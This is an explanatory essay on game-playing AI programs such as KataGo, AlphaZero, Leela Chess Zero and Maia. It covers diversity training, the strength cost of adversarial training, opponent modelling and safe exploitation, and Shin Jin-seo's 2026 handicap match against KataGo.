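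In *Diversifying AI*, Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023) trained a team of chess players with less computation by having them all share one network, with an extra input that selects which of them is playing. One player trains only to win. Each of the others also gets a reward for placing its pieces differently from its most similar teammate.

A reward for being different can easily produce bad chess. Zahavy and colleagues note that simply adding the two rewards together often gives players that are either good or different. They therefore multiply the diversity reward by

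1 − (d/ℓ₀)³,

where d measures how far a player's typical piece placement is from its nearest teammate's, and ℓ₀ is the desired distance. At half the desired distance the factor is 0.875, which pushes the players apart. At the desired distance it is zero, so only winning matters. At twice the distance it is −7, which pulls them back together.

The best player in the team was 30 Elo points stronger than an ordinary AlphaZero, which corresponds to an expected score of 54%. Different players were better in different openings, and choosing among them raised the advantage to 50 points, or 57%. The team also solved more puzzles that people can solve but that are hard for chess programs. Some of those results count a puzzle as solved if any player finds the answer, which overstates what the team could do in a game, where it isn't told which player is right. Consulting every player also requires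 a separate search for each.

Zahavy and colleagues also tried more elaborate ways of choosing which players should meet, but these did not substantially improve on self-play or PSRO. They suggest this is because chess is transitive, which may be true among players who are all trying to play good chess. That claim is much less convincing for an opponent trained only to beat one frozen program, like the ring adversary in Go, and their team of players included no such opponent.

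### A budget of ten million games

Suppose developers can run 10 million training games and know of 1,000 variants of a weakness. The table shows the effect of using different shares of the games on those variants. The fourth column is the standard error of the observed win rate for one variant, assuming its true win rate is 50%.

| Share of games | Special games | Games per variant | Standard error | Ordinary games left |
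|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 8,000 | 8 | 18 points | 9.99 million |
| 1% | 100,000 | 100 | 5 points | 9.9 million |
| 18% | 1.8 million | 1,800 | 1.2 points | 8.2 million |

The smallest share is the initial share of KataGo's seeded games, and the largest is the share of games against adversaries in the nine-round experiment. Eight results are too few to reliably distinguish a variant that wins half the time from one that wins 80% of the time, while 1,800 are enough to reveal a difference of three percentage points.

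These figures treat the variants as unrelated. If the network also learned about ten similar variants from each game, eight games per variant could have the effect of nearly a hundred. KataGo's results with rings suggest that its network generalises much less than this. Even the largest budget also doesn't directly help with a variant missing from the list.

With special games taking up 18% of the total, the developers would need 12.2 million games to keep 10 million ordinary ones. The effect of losing ordinary games depends on how far training has progressed. In Wu's two-day runs, the last fifth of the computation added about 53 Elo points. KataGo's May 2024 network had used 24% more computation than the December 2023 one, but Tseng and colleagues rated it only 16 points higher at 64 visits. An 18% share might therefore lower a new program's rating by about 50 points and a mature one's by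 much less, assuming the special games taught it nothing about ordinary Go. The estimate for a mature program is very rough because a 16-point difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the ratings.

### Does safety cost strength?

Tseng and colleagues point out that Go has no fundamental trade-off between ordinary and worst-case performance, because perfect play would be both the strongest and the safest. In practice, a program's training games, network size and search time are limited, so work on rare positions can take resources away from common ones.

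Better training can improve both. In Connect Four, Kong and colleagues' program played an average of 5.3 moves before its first mistake when they added a solver's labels to its training, compared with 0.9 under standard training. The standard program's errors were therefore not necessary for strong play elsewhere. Full-board Go has no solver, so a developer who wants better labels for rare positions has to devote games or search to them.

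The nine-round experiment gives the clearest measurement of lost strength. When Tseng and colleagues matched the final, hardened network against the 2022 network it came from, with 4,096 visits each, the original won 66% of the games, a difference of about 115 Elo points. The hardened network lost despite its extra training, most of which was still self-play.

The games against adversaries may not explain all of this loss. To simplify the work, Tseng and colleagues also trained under a single rule set and switched off several of KataGo's training features, including handicap games, alternative moves, random openings and fast searches. Removing fast searches weakened the network in Wu's much shorter training runs. Nobody trained a comparison network with the same settings but without the adversaries, so we can't separate the two effects. The network remained far above human level, because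 a loss of 115 points is small compared with the original's lead over the best human players.

The loss of strength also depends on the mix of training data and on how fast the network changes. In preliminary tests, Tseng and colleagues trained copies of the 2022 network on data with between 25% and 99% ordinary self-play. Ordinary strength often fell sharply when that share was 80% or less, and the network learned to beat the adversary more slowly when it was 95% or more. They chose 90%, which corresponds to 82% of games. Training at KataGo's default learning rate, which controls the size of each update, also caused a large initial drop in strength, so they used a tenth of that rate.

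KataGo's seeded games make up a far smaller share of its training, and its main networks kept gaining rating after the project introduced them. Without a matching run that left them out, we can't tell whether they reduced that gain by a few points or not at all. The measured conflict therefore comes from training with an especially large share of adversarial games, and even there it looks more like an effect of training than a permanent limit on how safe a strong program can be.

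### Choosing a worse move in a real game

Forcing variety in a real game does much more direct harm. In the earlier pile game, where players take one or two stones and the last stone wins, a player facing ten stones wins by always leaving a multiple of three. Suppose this player makes the other move 10% of the time, to be less predictable. This has no benefit against a perfect opponent, who can always take one stone and so make the player choose four times, at 10, 8, 5 and 2 stones. The player then wins only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66% of the games instead of all of them.

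Varying between equally good moves does not weaken a program's play, but the program has only estimates of how good its moves are. Choosing moves at a low temperature is a reasonable compromise. In Wu's matches against other programs, both sides chose their first 20 moves with a temperature of 0.2, which makes each move's probability proportional to the fifth power of its visit count. If the favourite has 600 visits and the only alternative has 300, the alternative is chosen just 3% of the time, but with 540 visits it is chosen 37% of the time. Most of the variety therefore comes from moves that the search rates almost equally.

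Forcing the search to look wider also leaves fewer visits for looking deeper. If a program with 800 visits had to spend two on each of 250 legal moves, it would use 500 before it could examine any line in depth. KataGo turns off its noise and forced visits in the games that decide whether a new network is good enough to replace the old one, because it is supposed to play as well as it can in those games.

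Accepting a small loss can still make sense when the program's preferred move is flawed and some opponents know it. Suppose the preferred move wins 90% of games against ordinary opponents but always loses to a prepared one, while the second choice wins 88% against everyone. Switching to the second choice wins more games only when more than about 2.2% of opponents are prepared. Choosing between the two moves at random is never better than always playing the one with the higher overall win rate, because the opponent sees the move before replying. Identifying prepared opponents would therefore help more than making the program unpredictable.

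## Why these systems do not adapt to an individual opponent

KataGo and AlphaZero cannot recognise a prepared opponent and switch away from their preferred line. They play the sixth game of a match without using any information from the first five. Their value networks predict results against a copy of the same program, the networks' weights do not change during a match, and one person plays far too few games to retrain them in the usual way.

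### What the value network predicts

David Wu, who developed KataGo, says in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that in self-play the program "doesn't really have an opponent other than itself". He named it after kata, the martial arts forms that people practise alone.

If Black received one free stone, early KataGo networks might predict that Black would win by 20 points, although the stone is worth only about 14. According to the release notes in KataGo's *New Run, JP Rules, Handicap play, Lead Estimation*, the prediction was correct for self-play, because the copy that was behind took extra risks to catch up and lost another six points on average. Later networks also estimate how many points would make the game even.

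For an opponent who is not a copy, such predictions can miss something important. Suppose a chess program can choose between moves A and B, and both hold a draw. A copy of the program always finds the right reply, so self-play rates both moves at 0.5, counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half. A particular human opponent goes wrong 30% of the time after A and 5% of the time after B, and each error loses the game. The program's expected scores against this person are

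A: 0.30 × 1 + 0.70 × 0.5 = 0.65

B: 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525.

Over 100 games, A is worth 12.5 points more, but a program trained by self-play has no reason to prefer it.

To find the difference, the search would need an opponent model, a prediction of how this person will move. On the opponent's turns, it would average over the replies the person is likely to play instead of assuming the best one:

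v(s) = Σ_a m(a|s) · v(position after a),

where m(a|s) is the model's probability for reply a in position s. The ring adversary's search did something very similar, with KataGo's own policy network as the model.

### Fixed weights and few games

KataGo's network receives the board, the rules and a few recent moves. It gets no record of earlier games and no information about who is playing, so a defeat has no effect on the next game.

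A program could adapt without changing its weights if its network received the opponent's past games as an input. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026), a paper on exploiting opponents safely, cites several systems that train on a population of opponents and then identify during play which kind they are facing. The usual Go and chess networks do not receive an opponent's past games.

Retraining on one person's games is difficult because there are too few of them. Suppose developers want to know whether a new opening wins 55% of games against someone or only 50%. With n games, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.25/n), which falls to five percentage points at n = 384. Even with that many games, they would detect a true 55% win rate only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 784 games. At one game a day, collecting them would take more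 than two years, and the person's play would probably have changed by then.

A player's moves provide more information than the results of games. If the program could offer this person moves A and B repeatedly, about 30 tries of each would usually distinguish an error rate of 30% from one of 5%. But the same middle-game position hardly ever comes up 30 times, so the program would have to infer the person's weakness from mistakes in other positions. Wu told Go Magic that people can often grasp a concept from a few examples, while networks seem to need a great many.

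### Exploiting an opponent safely

Poker researchers have studied how to exploit an opponent without becoming exploitable in return. Suppose, for example, that an opponent in rock-paper-scissors seems to play rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Always playing paper wins 0.25 points per game on average, but loses every game if the opponent switches to scissors.

The restricted Nash response, which Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling introduced in 2007, is a way to hedge. The player assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays whatever hurts the player most, then calculates the best strategy for that mixture. In this example, the answer depends on p as follows:

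| Trust in the model, p | Strategy | Average result if the model is right | Worst average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | each option 1/3 of the time | 0 | 0 |
| 2/3 to 8/9 | paper 2/3, rock 1/3 | +0.17 | −0.33 |
| above 8/9 | always paper | +0.25 | −1 |

The middle strategy keeps two-thirds of the gain and cuts the worst possible loss by two-thirds. *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes a better trade-off in earlier experiments, where some values of p made a player much less exploitable and only slightly reduced its gains.

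Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm (2015) set a stricter condition: the player must expect at least the value of the game over the whole match, whatever the opponent does. The player may therefore risk only what the opponent has already lost through mistakes. If the opponent makes a mistake that loses 0.2 points on average against sound play, the player can next try a strategy that might lose up to 0.2. This works in poker, where a player who calls with a hopeless hand loses money even to an opponent who isn't trying to exploit the mistake. It doesn't work in rock-paper-scissors, because playing each move a third of the time scores zero on average against every strategy.

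Both methods require the player to know its own worst case. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* calculates this exactly. Its program uses the frequencies of the opponent's actions to propose a new strategy, then computes a best response to that strategy in the full game before deciding how far to use it. This works only in games small enough to solve. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, relax the condition for larger forms of poker, where programs only approximate an equilibrium. They replace the value of the game with the worst result the program could get with its existing strategy. In Go this would guarantee almost nothing, because an adversary can already beat KataGo in most games, so nearly any change would count as safe.

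Exploiting an opponent is in one respect easier in games of perfect information. Choosing A over B in the chess example is safe because the worst result is still a draw, but in rock-paper-scissors an opponent can take advantage of any departure from playing each option a third of the time. A chess or Go program could use an opponent model only to choose among moves of equal minimax value, which would leave its worst-case result unchanged.

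That guarantee holds in solved endgames, where the program can know the true values. Elsewhere it is only as good as the value network.

### Handicap games in Go

An opponent model is most useful in a lost position, which is where a player giving a handicap usually starts. Every move in a lost position has the same minimax value, and the player can win only by finding positions in which the opponent will make mistakes.

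KataGo has a setting for games between players of unequal strength, called the playout doubling advantage. In some training games, one copy gets up to eight times as many visits as the other, and both receive the ratio as an input. The stronger side learns to prefer positions in which a shallow search goes wrong, while the weaker side learns to keep the game simple. Wu, writing as lightvector in *KataGo new run*, explains that the weaker side never plays badly on purpose and is weaker only because it searches less. In a handicap game, the setting makes KataGo play more aggressively, and according to the release notes it may overplay a little.

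The same network plays both sides, so any trick that the stronger side discovers soon stops working. Wu thinks this favours general strategies, and he notes that positions that are hard for KataGo with little search also tend to be hard for weaker people. But he considers the training a minor adaptation because it contains nothing about habits that human players share. He believes, from observation rather than hard data, that strong humans are better than KataGo at giving much weaker players handicaps of more than six stones. He would start building a good handicap program by modelling human play from the millions of games available online.

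### Contempt and odds chess

The chess program Leela Chess Zero has a feature called contempt (Lc0, 2023). Leela's network predicts the chances of a win, a draw and a loss, and contempt adjusts these predictions to the rating difference between the players. For games in which Leela starts without a knight, the suggested settings assume a playing level of 2700 and a 250-point advantage for Leela.

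This opponent model contains a single number, so two people with the same rating get the same treatment, even if one is poor at endgames and the other at defending the king. Contempt also leaves the policy network unchanged, so the developers recommend a search of at least 10,000 positions to get the intended effect. In their tests, Leela played reasonably with up to a rook and a knight missing, but poorly when it started without a bishop.

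Grandmaster Matthew Sadler writes that finding the best move matters much less in odds chess than creating and keeping tension. Leela often has to make its position even worse, for example by sacrificing a couple of extra pawns, to get winning chances. The same style does badly against an opponent who exploits it. *LeelaKnightOdds* (Kaufman, 2023) points out that with "gigantic" contempt Leela can't be expected to match Stockfish from a balanced position.

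Lc0 (2024) then introduced a network trained specifically for games with missing pieces. In an unofficial knight-odds match against grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman, it reportedly won 19 games, drew three and lost two, although Lenderman is said to have started playing too fast after ten games.

By March 2026, Leela was giving much larger odds. Lc0 (2026) reports a blitz challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in return for one of the opponent's knights. After 300 games, mostly at three minutes per player, Leela had scored over 86% against international masters and a grandmaster, so the organisers allowed slightly more time. Leela used only one or two seconds per move.

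These results show how much a program can gain by playing for human mistakes, but they aren't evidence of adaptation to individuals, since Leela used the same network against everyone. Blitz also favours the program, because people make more mistakes when short of time. A human opponent can still prepare for a fixed bot. One player who studied the knight-odds version looked for sharp openings that suited him and kept starting new games until he got one.

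### Predicting one chess player

Maia is a family of chess networks built to predict the moves people will play. The networks are of the AlphaZero type, but they learn from human games and use no search. Each of the original models covered one rating band, such as players rated around 1100 or 1900.

*Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess* (2020, final version 2022) trained these models further on the games of individual players. The personal models gave the player's actual moves a higher probability than the general Maia did, whether the moves were good, small errors or serious blunders. The more the two models disagreed about a move, the more likely the personal one was to be right. The paper suggests using this to show players their characteristic mistakes, but an opponent could also use it to look for those mistakes.

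The personal models needed about 5,000 games per player before they improved on the general model. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) reduces this number with a method called Maia4All, which first learns from a set of prototype players, then describes a new player by matching them to the prototypes. With 20 games from the new player, or about 800 positions, its move predictions were over 1.9 percentage points more accurate than Maia's. For the prototype players, who had about 2,500 games each, the gain was a little over 2.5 points. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the first 20 games, although the two figures are for different players.

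The general models have improved too. *Amadeus* (2026) uses Maia-3, which predicts the exact move a player makes 57.1% of the time. In its experiment, *Amadeus* leaves out every game that a group of players played against each other and builds a model of each player from the rest. It then has the models play each other and compares the results with the games it left out.

Predicting a player's moves is far from enough to beat that player. A model that is right 57.1% of the time will predict ten moves in a row only about once in 270 attempts, if its errors are independent. A long plan that depends on exact replies will usually fail, so an attacker needs a plan that works against many replies, such as the ring attack.

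Accuracy is also a poor measure of how useful a model is for winning. In the example with moves A and B, suppose one model gives no chance of an error after either move, while another correctly gives a 30% chance of an error after A. Both name the right reply as the most likely move, so both are accurate 70% of the time after A and 95% after B, but only the second shows that A is the better choice. *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) similarly criticizes move accuracy for ignoring the natural variability of human decisions. Perplexity, which falls as a model gives more probability to the moves people play, would distinguish the two models. Maia4All lowered perplexity by 1.1 with 20 games.

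A program that exploits a model of one person's play also changes the games that person plays. It would steer towards positions the person normally avoids, where the model has the least data, and the person may start to play differently after a few losses. A fair test would compare the program's wins against the real player with and without the personal model, using the same amount of search. There is little practical demand for this kind of adaptation in games without a handicap, because the best programs already beat everyone.

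### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In the July 2026 match between Shin Jin-seo and KataGo, only Shin adapted to his opponent. He chose a two-stone handicap because, as he told Son of Korea JoongAng Daily, three stones would give him the advantage. According to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*, he had never lost to KataGo with three stones, and had never won with two, in practice games before the invitation. He won more often once he began preparing for the match.

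Shin had not played the exact machine he would face, but expected it to be about as strong as the KataGo he used at home. He planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead of about 18 points until the end.

Shin had five hours per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move on four consumer graphics cards. Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) reports that KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Frank Lantz interviewed in August 2026, says the organisers also turned down some of KataGo's handicap features.

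In the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to a corner, three spaces from Shin's stone. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless. Morse recalls Shin saying afterwards that he took the move to mean KataGo was playing to exploit him. He first became too cautious and then too aggressive. KataGo took the lead in a fight at the bottom of the board, and Shin resigned after 245 moves.

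Morse says that KataGo would almost never choose that approach with its handicap setting off, and nobody has explained why it did. The move lost only about one point, but it hurt a prepared human far more than that evaluation suggests. This is some support for varying a program's openings, though it is only one game.

The second game began with a corner sequence of more than 50 moves. The Chinese report identifies it as the flying dagger, the pattern that the vision transformer misplayed against Ryan Li. Shin knew the moves, and by the end of the sequence a quarter of the board was settled, which left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse points out that nothing in KataGo's input indicates that a human might have memorised such a sequence. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Shin later departed from his plan and cut a large white group in two at move 102, partly because he had plenty of time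 left. He won by 4.5 points, though his estimated chance of winning had dropped to 89% at one point, according to Kyunghyang Shinmun's *‘바둑’ 신진서, 현존 최강 ‘카타고’에 첫 공식 승리···이세돌 10년 만에 AI 넘었다*.

Shin won the third game by 11.5 points. He gave up about seven points of his initial lead, and Morse thinks he conceded most of them deliberately to simplify the position. This is close to what the theory of safe exploitation recommends, because Shin gave up points he could spare to avoid positions that suited his opponent, and kept enough to win.

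"Even when it is behind, it doesn't take desperate risks," Shin told The Korea Times about KataGo. Evidence from its score estimates suggests that in self-play the side that is behind does take extra risks, but they are ones that might work against another KataGo. The value network rates a trick as useless if a copy of KataGo would refute it, even if the trick would fool a tired human one time in five. KataGo also considers the score when it chooses moves. If that makes it prefer losing by ten points to losing by thirty, it will gamble less, although both count as a loss.

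Morse thinks the handicap setting would have made the fight in the second game harder for Shin, but KataGo would still have modelled Shin as a version of itself with less search. Morse considers Shin at least KataGo's equal at reading out sequences, but much weaker at judging positions. A KataGo with little search has roughly the opposite profile, because it keeps the full network's judgement but reads less deeply. If Morse is right, the setting prepares KataGo for an opponent whose weaknesses differ from Shin's.

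Three games provide little evidence of how often Shin would win. With two wins in three games, the 95% confidence interval for his win rate is 9% to 99%. Morse says that FineArt, another strong program, wins about 90% of its casual two-stone games against professionals. If Shin had a 10% chance of winning each game, his chance of winning at least two would be only 2.8%. If he had a one-in-three chance in each game, it would be 26%. So the result suggests that a well-prepared Shin does better than professionals usually do at this handicap, but it doesn't show that he is KataGo's equal at two stones.

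The match also provides no new evidence about the ring weakness, since Morse says the ring attack played no part in Shin's win. Shin won with sound Go, long preparation and a handicap, under conditions that limited KataGo's computation.

### Learning during the match

A program that updated itself between games would not keep losing in the same way. Even a simple rule could help, such as switching to the second-choice move after a loss. In the earlier example, the preferred move wins 90% of games against ordinary opponents but always loses to a prepared one, while the second choice wins 88% against everyone. Over ten games against a prepared opponent, a fixed program would lose all ten, while one that switched after its first loss would win an average of 7.9 of the remaining nine. Against ordinary opponents, switching would lower the win rate by at most two percentage points.

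This rule needs a sound alternative and a way to recognise that the same thing has happened again. An exact sequence of moves is easy to recognise, but a family of positions such as rings is much harder, so retraining the network seems attractive. In the nine-round experiment of Tseng and colleagues, one victim learned to beat the latest adversary with only 8 GPU-days of training. If we ignore differences between chips, the four graphics cards in Shin's match could do that much work in the two days between games. But that victim could play as many games as it needed against a frozen adversary, whereas nobody can generate thousands of new games against Shin from the one he has just won.

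The developers could instead train on variations of the lost game, with a model of Shin playing the other side. They would then depend on that model being accurate and have little time to check what else had changed. KataGo's 9×9 network forgot some full-board corner sequences when it trained on different games, and a hurried update during a match could do similar damage.

Updating also gives the opponent something new to manipulate. A rock-paper-scissors program that always plays the winning reply to its opponent's most frequent move is easy to beat, because the opponent can keep the same count and predict its next move. In chess or Go, an opponent could make deliberate mistakes in casual games to mislead the program in a game that matters. Suppose a safe line draws, while a risky one wins if the opponent errs and loses otherwise. If the opponent errs in seven of ten casual games, the risky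 line looks worth 0.7 points, compared with 0.5 for the safe one. The program then chooses the risky line in the game that matters, and the opponent plays the right reply and wins. Safe exploitation does not fully prevent this, because it protects only the total score over all games, so the program would also have to weight each game by its stakes.

A program that learns during a match still follows a fixed rule from the first game to the last, so the whole match has a best response, just as a single game does. An attacker with a copy of the program and its update rule can search for that response in private. The search should be harder than for a single game, because each attempt takes several games and includes retraining. If the update also uses fresh randomness or private data, the attacker cannot reproduce it exactly.

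The safest approach would be to check the worst case of every new strategy before using it, as in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*. For Go, the nearest substitute is to train an adversary against each updated network, which took Tseng and colleagues hundreds of GPU-days or more per attack. Developers could test a handful of networks this way before a match and let the program switch among them, but they could not test a network overnight when it had just learned from a defeat.
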